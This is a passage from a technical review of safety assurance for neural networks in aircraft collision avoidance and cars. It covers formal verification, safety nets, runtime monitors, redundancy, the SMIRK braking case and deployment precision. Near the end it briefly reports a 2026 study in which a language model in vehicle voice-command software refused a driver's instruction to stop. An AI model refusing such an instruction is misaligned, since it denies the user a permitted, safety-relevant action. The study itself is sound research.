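Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, avoids most of these cases in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear constraints. Reluplex treats a ReLU unit's input and output as separate variables, lets them be inconsistent at first, and then repairs them. It splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that once Reluplex had split about 10 per cent of the units, each remaining unit could be in only one of the two states.

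They tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for 42 networks each | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
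| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5.4 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested | Timed out |
| With a large vertical separation after a "weak left", the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample in the one network tested | 11 hours |

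The counterexample in the last row was a real error, an input for which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow, turned out to be false for 35 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they sometimes violated the property after an earlier instruction to turn. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable. A proof is useful only if the property is well chosen, and the experts had made this one too strict.

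The time needed also depends on how large a region the proof covers. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check whether small changes to an input could alter the advisory. For one input, ruling this out took six seconds when each value could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when each could change by up to 0.1. They also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network, but succeeded only with small networks.

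Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors do not strictly guarantee the results. The aircraft's computer also rounds, possibly differently.

### What verifiers attempt now

Researchers compare newer verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers turned the ten ACAS Xu properties into 186 questions and allowed 116 seconds for each. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

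In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest with 13 tools and 3,618 questions. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost 150, so one false proof cancelled 15 correct answers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates ranges for all the units on a graphics processor and splits cases where the ranges are too loose, much like the shortcut in the two-unit example. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding assistant.

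The networks in the contest range from about 100 weights to the 138 million of VGG-16, but the questions about large networks are much narrower. An ACAS Xu question can cover every encounter in which the intruder is directly ahead. A VGG-16 question covers one photograph and asks whether limited changes to its pixels, in some cases a single pixel, could change the label. There are 18 VGG-16 questions, with a total time limit of six hours. Other image networks were simplified before being used in the contest. The main part of a YOLO object detector was replaced with a much smaller network that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, and a vision transformer, another common type of image network, was cut down to two or three layers.

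A developer who wants to use a proof as certification evidence also has to trust the verifier that produced it. The competition checks verifiers for false proofs with a set of questions in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find. A tool that claims to have proved one of these properties almost certainly has a bug.

### Letting the table correct the network

Neither Reluplex nor its successors can correct a wrong advisory. But if the developer still has the original table, the program can use it wherever the network is wrong, a design called a safety net.

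Christensen and colleagues describe the original version, which Damour and colleagues published in 2021. Damour's team fixed the aircraft speeds and the time to conflict, and divided the remaining situations into 304,000 boxes with edges taken from the table. For each box, verifiers including Reluplex tried to prove that the network's advisories were consistent with the table throughout the box. If they could not, the program stored the table's entries for that box. In flight, the program checks the stored boxes first and uses the network only if the situation falls outside them. The two best networks agreed with the table in about 95 to 96 per cent of cases. The stored entries took up less than 0.2 MB, while the networks took up 122 MB and 218 MB.

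Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) replaced the proofs with a test of every possible input. They used simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems, in which each input takes one of a limited set of values, so the number of states is finite. They ran each network on every state and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. Because the test covers all the states, it proves that the network and the stored corrections together give the correct advisory in every one.

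They also varied the network architecture to find out which would make the whole system smallest. They tried three activation functions, four depths from two to seven layers, five widths from 25 to 200 units, and two ways of presenting the table to the network, and trained each of the 120 combinations five times. These choices worked best:

- ReLU left fewer errors than LeakyReLU and GELU, two smoother alternatives. Christensen and colleagues think its sharp bend suits a table in which the advice changes abruptly.
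- Three to five layers were best, and the number of errors rose again in deeper networks.
- Beyond 50 to 100 units per layer, extra width hardly reduced the typical number of errors, and results varied more between training runs.
- Training the network to pick the best advisory, instead of reproducing every score, usually cut errors by a factor of ten or more.

The final systems had these sizes. The last row is a separate calculation for comparison, and a MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.

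| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| States per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Layers and units per layer | 3 × 100 | 5 × 100 |
| States where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table with one byte per state | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

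Christensen and colleagues compare the combined sizes with the 4 GiB that a full table would need, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system. The comparison favors the safety net, because the full table covers far more situations and stores a score for every advisory, while their system only has to return one of five or nine advisories for each state on a small grid. A plain list of those advisories, in a fixed order, would do the same job without a network and take less space. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but half a byte is enough to store one of nine advisories, so the plain list would take about 17 MiB.

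A network would be more useful on a larger grid, but nobody has tested that. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in their version, which assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Each of the 40 networks would need 4.2 million corrections if it were still right for 99.65 per cent of states. At 13 bytes each in their compact format, the corrections for all 40 networks would take up more than 2 GB. They present their results as a demonstration of the method and warn readers against using them to estimate the size of a certified system.

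The guarantee also applies only to points on the grid. Between them, the program uses the nearest point, whereas the original table-based systems interpolate between scores. The horizontal grid has bearings every nine degrees and, from 25,000 to 40,000 feet, distances every 5,000 feet. An intruder at 27,400 feet therefore gets the advisory for 25,000 feet. The 2021 design was slower to build, but its proofs covered every situation in each box, including those between grid points.

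Christensen and colleagues argue that the complete check satisfies several of EASA's objectives. Under LM-04, the generalisation bound is zero on the grid, because the training data include every valid input. Under LM-10 and IMP-11, the check verifies the network against its specification for every valid input. They used the same data for training, validation and testing, although DM-06 asks for three separate sets. Reusing the data is reasonable for a network that only has to memorise a known table, but a developer would need EASA to accept this.

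This design makes the network architecture almost irrelevant to safety. A less accurate network needs more corrections and more memory, but the combined system still returns the right advisory for every state on the grid. Engineers would still have to show that following the table's advisories prevents collisions.

### Design choices that make proofs easier

A developer without a complete table to rely on can choose a network that is easier to verify. The main choices concern the network's activation function, its size, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the input-output relationships it can represent.

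**Piecewise-linear activations.** A verifier can split ReLU into exact linear cases, but it has to enclose a smooth function such as GELU between approximate bounds. Some methods do not support smooth functions at all. Brat notes in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* that some of NASA's results apply only to ReLU networks. ReLU was also the most accurate activation function in the collision-avoidance study. EASA accepts any activation function that the developer can justify, and ease of proof would be a better justification than most.

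A smaller network has fewer possible cases to check. For the collision-avoidance grids, a width of 100 was enough. Images are much harder. The two reduced vision transformers in the competition, which their developers had also trained to resist small changes, correctly classified about 60 and 62 per cent of a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary networks score well over 90 per cent on the same photographs. The gap reflects both size and training. A pedestrian detector with accuracy that low would be useless, even if its properties could be proved.

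**Bounded sensitivity.** A developer can restrict the weights so that no output changes by more than *L* times the largest change in any input. If the best score leads the next one by *m*, the network's answer cannot change as long as every input changes by less than

*m* / (2*L*)

With a lead of 0.6 and *L* = 3, this distance is 0.1, and it can be calculated without searching through on and off cases. But the limits for successive layers multiply, so six layers that can each double a change give *L* = 64, and the distance shrinks to about 0.005. To keep *L* small, the developer has to restrict every layer, which usually makes the network less accurate on images because it cannot react strongly to small details that matter.

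Developers can also encourage stability during training. In interval-bound propagation, the training program calculates the range of outputs for a box of inputs around each example and penalises the network if that range includes a wrong answer. One benchmark in the competition contains networks with the same architecture, seven layers of 250 ReLU units, trained in three ways, two of which are meant to make verification easier. In another benchmark, units that were always on or always off have been replaced with units that can switch, which makes the network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. A rule on the number of layers or units would therefore not guarantee that a network is easy to verify.

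**Built-in monotonicity.** Engineers sometimes know that an output should never fall when an input rises. A ReLU network is guaranteed to behave this way if all its weights are zero or positive, though its biases can have any sign. For example, a developer could use such a network to estimate braking distance from speed. These networks cannot represent a relationship that rises and then falls, so they would not suit the whole of ACAS Xu, where the best turn depends on the intruder's bearing in a more complicated way. A Collins Aerospace benchmark uses networks without this guarantee to estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, so verifiers check after training whether the estimate moves in the right direction near selected inputs. The 2026 competition added a monotonicity benchmark for ACAS Xu, written in a new version of the specification language that can refer to several runs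 of a network in one property.

**Built-in symmetry.** If the correct advice for an intruder on the left is the mirror image of the advice for one on the right, the program can use the network only for intruders on the right and swap left and right for the others. This halves the range of bearings the proof has to cover, but it works only if the table is symmetrical. An intruder exactly ahead is its own mirror image, so left and right turns must have equal scores, and the developer needs a separate rule to choose between them.

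A related change, giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself, could also improve accuracy. Bearings of −180° and 180° are the same direction, but a network receives them as very different numbers. When Christensen and colleagues compared architectures, the horizontal networks typically made errors on a larger share of states than the vertical ones, although the final horizontal networks did better. They think the angles are one reason for the difference and suggest this change, but they have not tested it.

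### What a proof about a camera network can cover

The ACAS Xu properties refer to quantities such as distance and bearing, and engineers can check the network's answers against the table. A network that processes photographs has no such table. An input image for VGG-16 consists of 150,528 numbers, and nobody can specify which combinations show a pedestrian. Even with only two brightness levels per number, there would be 2^150,528 possible images, so checking them all is also impossible.

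Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness. They take one photograph with a known label and ask whether any small change to it could alter the network's answer. In the vision-transformer benchmark, each pixel value can change by at most one brightness step out of 255. A proof covers every image within that limit, but not other photographs. It also doesn't show that the original answer was right, because the network could give the same wrong answer for every image within the limit. A developer has to check the answer against the label, which is only possible for photographs that already exist.

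The international standard ISO/IEC 24029 covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and Part 2, from 2023, sets out how to use formal methods. Part 2 describes properties such as stability (whether the answer stays the same throughout a stated set of inputs) and sensitivity (how much the output can vary within that set). It applies to neural networks in general, not just those in cars or aircraft. The developer still has to choose the set of inputs and decide how much variation is acceptable, so a company could follow the method and prove something too narrow to matter on the road.

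Another approach replaces the pixels with a few meaningful numbers. One competition benchmark uses a generator, a network that produces a picture of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. Verifiers treat the two as one network with five inputs and try to prove that the estimate stays close to the input distance. This is much more like an ACAS Xu property, because the correct answer is known. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a vehicle half hidden by spray, the proof does not cover that case. Nobody can prove that the generator covers everything a real camera might record.

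NASA researchers have also tried inferring properties from a trained network instead of writing them by hand. According to Brat's slides, their tool Prophecy infers likely rules of the form "if the input is in this region, the output has this property", and then tries to prove them. This could help engineers find regions where a network behaves consistently. But the rules describe what the network already does, so engineers still have to judge whether that behaviour is correct, and for photographs they have no written specification to compare it with.

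## Can the system around the network make up for its weaknesses?

Nobody can yet prove much about a network that processes photographs, so developers often add other software to catch its mistakes. The stored corrections for the collision-avoidance networks do this, but they depend on a complete table of right answers, which no pedestrian detector has. ISO 26262 also covers fault tolerance, the methods for keeping a system safe when part of it goes wrong. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using these methods to "wrap" a trained component that developers cannot make safe enough by itself.

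### The mechanisms in ISO 26262

The first edition of Part 6 lists six mechanisms for detecting errors and four for handling them. Salay and Czarnecki assessed how well each would work with a trained component:

| Mechanism | Purpose | With a trained component |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | Detects values outside set limits | Works as before |
| Control flow monitoring | Detects a program that gets stuck or runs steps in the wrong order | Works as before |
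| Plausibility check | Compares a value with what is physically possible | Needs a partial specification |
| Detection of data errors | Finds corrupted data | Needs a partial specification |
| External monitor | Watches the component from a separate program or device | Needs a partial specification |
| Diverse design | Uses different versions for the same job | Works if the models or training data differ |
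| Static recovery | Returns the program to a known state | Works on the software that runs the network |
| Graceful degradation | Keeps the system going with reduced functions | Works as before |
| Independent parallel redundancy | Runs independent versions side by side | Needs diversity |
| Correcting codes | Repair corrupted data | Work as before |

The entry on data errors seems too strict, since a checksum can detect a changed weight without a description of a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues note that graceful degradation is the only error-handling mechanism the standard highly recommends at ASIL C. At ASIL D, the standard also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, which for a pedestrian detector would mean a second, independent detector.

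The safety mechanisms that work as before catch crashed programs and corrupted numbers, but a detector that misses a pedestrian still returns a normal list of bounding boxes, on time and with values in range. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) calls this a silent failure because the output is confident but wrong and the rest of the car receives no error code.

### Five designs and what they need

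Salay and Czarnecki describe several ways to combine these mechanisms around a network. In a safety envelope, a hand-written program enforces a stricter safety requirement than the network's own, and the network optimises the car's behaviour within those limits. This works only if someone can specify the stricter requirement completely. In their example, the program distinguishes objects from empty space, and the car avoids every object, whether or not it is a pedestrian. The car may then brake for a plastic bag, as it may under their rule on obstacles within 10 metres.

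A simplex design uses the network until its confidence is low, then switches to a cautious rule that engineers can verify. The rule might treat every object under eight feet tall as a pedestrian. That would be far too cautious for constant use, but it still rules out some objects. The design needs a safe rule and a trustworthy measure of confidence, because the program never switches if the network is confident and wrong. Salay and Czarnecki warn that one common measure becomes less reliable for rare inputs, where the fallback matters most.

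A gated design applies the written rules first and sends the network only the cases those rules cannot decide. The rules must therefore be ones a program can compute. A rule about height works if a sensor can measure height, but a rule such as "has two legs" does not, because nobody can fully define a leg in pixels.

A runtime check compares the network's output with a partial specification and triggers a safe response if they conflict. It requires both that specification and a safe state for the car to enter. An ensemble, in which several models vote, doesn't require a description of a pedestrian, but it helps only if the models fail on different images.

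Written rules of this kind are better at removing false alarms than at finding missed people. A height limit can reject a ten-foot "pedestrian" that the network reports. If the network reports nothing, there is no box to measure, and the check has to use another sensor or earlier images.

### A monitor that uses earlier images

Yang and Wang tested a runtime check on a YOLO pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. When the detector classifies an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, its confidence must stay above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames while the object remains there. They wrote this rule in a formal logic and used a tool to turn it into a small program, which took less than 0.1 per cent of the detector's computing time.

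The tests covered 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor flagged 29 of those 31. In one flagged run, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because someone it had been tracking had vanished without leaving the area.

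In the two runs that the monitor missed, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule did not apply because it covers only objects classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. They can check this rule in a simulator, where the true identity of each object is available, but a monitor on the road would need its own way of recognising the pedestrian.

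A high detection rate mostly shows that the monitor implements its rule correctly, because Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the detector's output broke that same rule. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent. If each alarm triggered an emergency stop, that rate would mean one needless stop in about every 28 runs.

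They describe three possible responses to an alarm:

- A fail-safe system brings the car to a controlled stop.
- A fail-operational system switches to a backup, preferably a simpler one without a network.
- A fail-degraded system slows down, leaves a longer gap to the car ahead and alerts the driver.

### Splitting an ASIL between two elements

ISO 26262 rewards some of these designs with a lower ASIL for the network. Under a procedure called ASIL decomposition, developers give the same safety requirement to two elements and may develop one or both of them to a lower level than the original. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to meet the requirement alone. The permitted splits are:

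| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

Developers must still test the combined system at the original level, and the targets for random hardware failures do not change. Two copies of the same program do not count as independent for this purpose, because they contain the same design faults.

The split into D + QM looks the most attractive for a neural network, because the network would need only the company's normal quality process and a conventional monitor would carry all of ASIL D. When one element performs the function and another guards against its errors, the standard advises giving the higher level to the guard, which is usually smaller and simpler. Salay and Czarnecki similarly suggest a high-ASIL monitor that disables the function when it finds an error.

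Whether the monitor can meet that level depends on the hazard. If the hazard is unnecessary braking, a short program can block braking unless the radar also detects an object, and engineers can fully specify and test that program. If the hazard is a missed pedestrian, a monitor that meets the requirement alone has to detect pedestrians itself, so it has the same specification problem as the network unless it is acceptable for the car to stop for every object.

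The monitor also needs a safe state to put the car in. A driver-assistance function can switch itself off and warn the driver, but a driverless car on a motorway has no safe state it can reach as quickly.

### When two detectors miss the same person

Developers who cannot write such a monitor may use a second network instead. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects a pedestrian. If the misses are independent, together they miss 1 in 1,000,000.

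Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as fog, that defeats both. Engineers often model this with a factor β, the share of failures that affect both at once. If *p* is the probability that one detector misses someone, the probability that both do is approximately

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. The shared cause accounts for nearly all the remaining risk:

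| Share of misses with a common cause | Both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 2,000 |

Adding a third detector that fails in the same fog would improve the 10 per cent case only from about 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 10,000. Reducing the overlap to 1 per cent would improve it ninefold.

Disproving independence is much easier than confirming a joint miss rate of one in a million. On 100,000 independent test images with pedestrians, each detector would miss about 100. If the misses were independent, the developers would expect 0.1 images that both detectors missed. If a tenth of each detector's misses had a common cause, they would expect about ten.

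The evidence from software in general is discouraging. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. All the versions ran on the same million inputs, and at least two failed on 1,255 of them, far more than if the versions had failed independently.

Neural networks seem to have the same problem. In 2020 Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann compared the errors of image classifiers picture by picture. Convolutional networks got the same pictures wrong far more often than their accuracy alone would explain, whatever their architecture. A recurrent network, which feeds its results back into earlier steps, behaved much like an ordinary one. People's errors overlapped with the networks' little more than chance would predict. These were classifiers trained on a standard set of photographs,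 not pedestrian detectors, so the results do not give a value of β for a car. But they make it hard to claim that two networks fail independently just because their layers differ.

In Salay and Czarnecki's example of an ensemble, different types of model learn from the same data, so they could all miss a kind of pedestrian that the data lacks. Salay and colleagues had earlier suggested using different training sets as well. Adding a different sensor, such as lidar, would probably help more because lidar works without daylight, although heavy snow can impair both lidar and cameras.

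Developers also have to choose which kind of error to reduce. If the car brakes when either detector reports a pedestrian, it misses fewer people but brakes for every false alarm from either one. If it brakes only when both agree, it brakes for fewer false alarms but misses more people. The runway-sign system, which blocks its output when its two networks disagree, takes the second approach.

### SMIRK, a complete case

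*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a trained component, along with its code and data. SMIRK is an emergency-braking demonstrator that runs in a simulator. Its safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that calls for 34 pieces of documentation and evidence. The system's operating conditions are deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

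If SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, the program sends the latest camera image to a YOLO detector with about 7.5 million weights. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. A few written rules then exclude impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes at full power only if all these checks pass.

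The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into 1,024 numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It should rebuild images like those it was trained on well and others badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object, does not brake for it, and ignores it from then on.

The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This allowed it to detect nightfall or heavy fog, but small objects such as cones hardly affected the result. They switched to the area around the object the detector had reported, so the check can't find anyone the detector missed. The check was also unreliable at close range, so they turned it off for objects within 10 metres.

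This design reduces false alarms but misses more pedestrians. Borg and colleagues chose it after a hazard analysis. They reasoned that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, but can do almost nothing when the car brakes for no reason.

Engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on 208,884 simulated images, with these results:

| Measure | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
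|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 metres | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 metres | 210 | 2,972 |
| False detections per image within 80 metres (limit 0.1%) | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Miss rate within 50 metres (limit 7%) | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 metres | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections, but adding the autoencoder brings them well below it. SMIRK rejected all the geometric shapes that stood in for other objects. The remaining 23 false detections were pedestrians whose predicted boxes overlapped too little with the true ones, so braking for them would have been appropriate. Borg and colleagues write that most were distant children, but their tables show 21 of the 23 within 50 metres and only five children within 80 metres.

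Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row does not support this. The written requirement is that in 99 per cent of five-frame sequences, the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. That allows 1 per cent of sequences to fail, but the results table allows 3 per cent. With the autoencoder, SMIRK meets only the 3 per cent limit.

The autoencoder added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car, where a miss is most dangerous, and 2,546 of them were images of a male construction worker. He is one of eight human figures in the simulator. The developers trained on three and kept another three for the final test: the construction worker, a businesswoman and a child. The autoencoder rejected him far more often than the other two, probably because he looked least like the people in the training images. He appears in roughly 30,000 of the images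 within 50 metres, so SMIRK missed him in more than 8 per cent of them. That would break the 7 per cent limit if it applied to each figure separately. Borg and colleagues analysed children in detail as the most difficult group, but not the construction worker.

The tests of the whole system did not reveal this. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one collision, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and braking barely slowed the car. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before it hit the pedestrian. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with geometric shapes. Only four of the pedestrian scenarios featured the construction worker, too few to measure how often SMIRK rejects him.

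Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. Almost nothing in the simulated scenes varies except the clouds, so the detector has seen hardly anything that a real camera might mistake for a person. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. They warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The project also removed most of the records of which partner contributed what, because the companies involved worried about liability. This would be a problem in a commercial safety case, where an assessor needs to know who did the work and who checked it.

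### One network from sensors to steering

SMIRK's checks depend on an intermediate result, the network's report of a pedestrian. An end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into steering commands, may not produce such a result. Without it, engineers can still check the final command, for example by blocking a turn towards an object that the radar detects, but they cannot check whether the network recognised a pedestrian.

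Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end networks. In their conclusion, they advised allowing machine learning only in individual components. Their main reason was that the standard assumes a stable hierarchy of components, which training doesn't produce. They added that an end-to-end network sometimes needs exponentially more training data than a program with separate parts, which makes it even harder to collect enough examples of dangerous situations.

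Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia had already argued in 2016 that a network trained as a whole would perform better, because it can optimise the driving itself instead of intermediate tasks that people have chosen, such as finding lane markings. Better performance would not answer the objection that nobody can assess the parts.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) come closer to an answer in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. One of them works for Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving software. They accept that developers of such systems can hardly rely on standards alone, because no validated standards for them exist. They propose dividing the safety argument, rather than the software, into parts that cover requirements, testing and the period after release. For each part, developers consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurement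 and environment, a checklist from factory quality control. They also write down possible objections, called defeaters, and either answer them or accept the remaining risk.

A checklist like this makes it harder to leave out a whole topic, such as monitoring after release. But it does not give developers the ability Salay and colleagues wanted, to verify one component and reuse the result. If a retrained network drives differently, developers may have to repeat much of the testing.

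Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz, the truck maker MAN and the chip maker Infineon, give some support to each side in *What's Really Different with AI?*. They agree that the opacity of networks makes it harder to assess a system through its structure. But they argue that much of the difficulty comes from the unpredictable road, which affects any automated car, however it is built. They also note that ISO/PAS 8800 gives no method for connecting the safety analysis of the whole system to a network's performance. An end-to-end network might make this connection simpler, since its output is already close to the car's behaviour.

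Companies have begun adopting end-to-end networks before the standards have settled the question. In 2024 Tesla replaced most of the hand-written code for city driving in its supervised driving software with an end-to-end network. Nissan announced in 2025 that it would use Wayve's software in its driver-assistance system from its 2027 financial year. The driving software that Nvidia presented for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in January 2026 runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional safety program, an arrangement close to a safety envelope.

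There is much less public evidence for these systems than for SMIRK. Tesla publishes the average distance its cars travel between crashes, which measures results on the road but depends on where and when people use the software. The paper by Chen and colleagues provides a template for a safety argument, not a finished safety case for a car on sale.

Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested four general-purpose language models in open-source software that turns a driver's spoken command into instructions for the vehicle. Some models took many seconds to respond, and one refused an instruction to stop. A carmaker would normally have no control over how such a model was trained, so it would depend heavily on checks around the model. Feakins and colleagues could not say how a safety monitor for this system would work.

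## Does the installed network match the one that was assessed?

Developers test and verify a network on their own computers, usually in a training framework such as PyTorch or Keras. The car or aircraft carries a different program, which may store numbers with fewer digits and run on another kind of processor. If the installed program gives different answers, evidence about the trained network does not cover it. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for developers to assess such differences, and EASA asks them to set a tolerance, but neither sets a maximum tolerance.

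### From the training framework to the chip

Developers first export the network to an exchange format, most often ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). ONNX defines a graph of operations, a set of number types and a list of built-in operators such as convolution. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) counts over 180 operators. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) found 149 additions and 217 updates to the operators in 18 versions, so identifying an operator requires its version number as well as its name.

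Errors at this stage tend to be mundane. *TorchLean* (2026) cites studies of bugs in deep learning that found wrong grid sizes, mismatched number types and different padding conventions. For example, one framework may add a border of zeros on all four sides of an image and another on only two. The outputs can have the same size, but the filters are applied at positions one pixel apart.

A compiler may then merge layers to save time. If one layer computes 2*x* + 1 and the next multiplies the result by 3 and subtracts 4, the compiler can replace both with 6*x* − 1. The answer is the same in exact arithmetic, but a reviewer can no longer match the installed program to the original layers one by one.

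Developers often also reduce the precision of the numbers (quantisation). Training commonly uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant decimal digits. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. If 255 of them cover weights from −1 to 1, the values are 1/127 apart, and a weight of 0.1234 becomes 16/127, or about 0.1260.

### Why the order of additions matters

Even without quantisation, two computers can get different results from the same weights. A 32-bit floating-point number has room for 24 binary digits, so it cannot represent 16,777,217 and the computer rounds that number to 16,777,216. Suppose a unit in a network has to add 16,777,216, 1 and 1, and then subtract 16,777,216:

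| Order of additions | Sum of the first three | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 | 16,777,216 | 0 |
| 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) | 16,777,218 | 2 |

The correct result is 2. After a ReLU, the unit is active in one program and inactive in the other, although both have the same weights and input. Numbers in real networks rarely vary this much in size, and the results usually differ around the seventh digit. But each output of the VGG-16 layer described earlier is a sum of 577 numbers, and the order in which they are added may depend on the compiler or the processor.

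Many processors also have a fused multiply-add instruction, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third, and rounds only the final result. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the computer rounds the product to 1.02 first. A fused instruction keeps the full product, 1.0201, and gives 0.0001.

### A description to build from

ED-324 places a document called the machine learning model description between the two halves of the W-shaped process. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, works out what this document should contain. It should define every operator unambiguously, give the rules for combining the operators, and include the final weights. It leaves out anything that matters only for training, such as the loss function.

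They distinguish four levels of detail, each of which includes the ones before it:

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics, with exact numbers |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result is too large for them |
| SL2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations for functions such as the exponential |
| SL3 | The use of the hardware, including rounding, registers and fused instructions |

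A trained model running in its framework has a definite behaviour at SL3, but hardly anyone has written it down, and it changes with each version of the framework. ONNX meets SL0 "more or less", in the paper's words. It falls short of SL1 because it names the number formats but doesn't define how operations behave outside their range. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines a language for stating the properties that verifiers try to prove, adds that ONNX still has no formal semantics, meaning a mathematical definition of what its models compute. A proof about an ONNX file therefore leaves some doubt about what the file computes.

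### An error budget

Rebuilding the training framework down to SL3 would be very expensive. Valot and colleagues propose allowing small differences, as long as the installed model still meets every requirement the trained model met. They call this semantics preservation.

Let *f* be the true values, *f*₁ the trained model and *f*₂ the installed one. For each measure of error *M*, the designer sets a limit *R*. The engineers then look for a tolerance ε and a reserve *g* such that

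if *M*(*f*, *f*₁) ≤ *R* − *g*, and no output of *f*₂ differs from that of *f*₁ by more than ε, then *M*(*f*, *f*₂) ≤ *R*

The simplest case is the mean absolute error. One of their models, which estimates a helicopter's weight, had a mean absolute error of 0.053 against a limit of 0.07, so the error stays within the limit if no output moves by more than a tolerance of 0.017. They repeat the calculation for eight measures and keep the smallest tolerance. For the weight estimator this is 0.008, from *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains.

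The engineers then only have to compare the two models with each other. They need no labels for this, so they could use far more inputs than the labelled test set contains.

The tests covered the weight estimator, on 4,288 samples, and a smaller network that estimates the loads on an aircraft, on 2,000. The 32-bit versions ran as C code on a PowerPC processor designed for embedded systems. The team tried the other formats only on an Intel server. The table shows the largest difference between the trained and converted models, with the paper's verdict:

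| Number format | Weight estimator (tolerance 0.008) | Load estimator (tolerance 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 16-bit "bfloat" (fewer significant digits) | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
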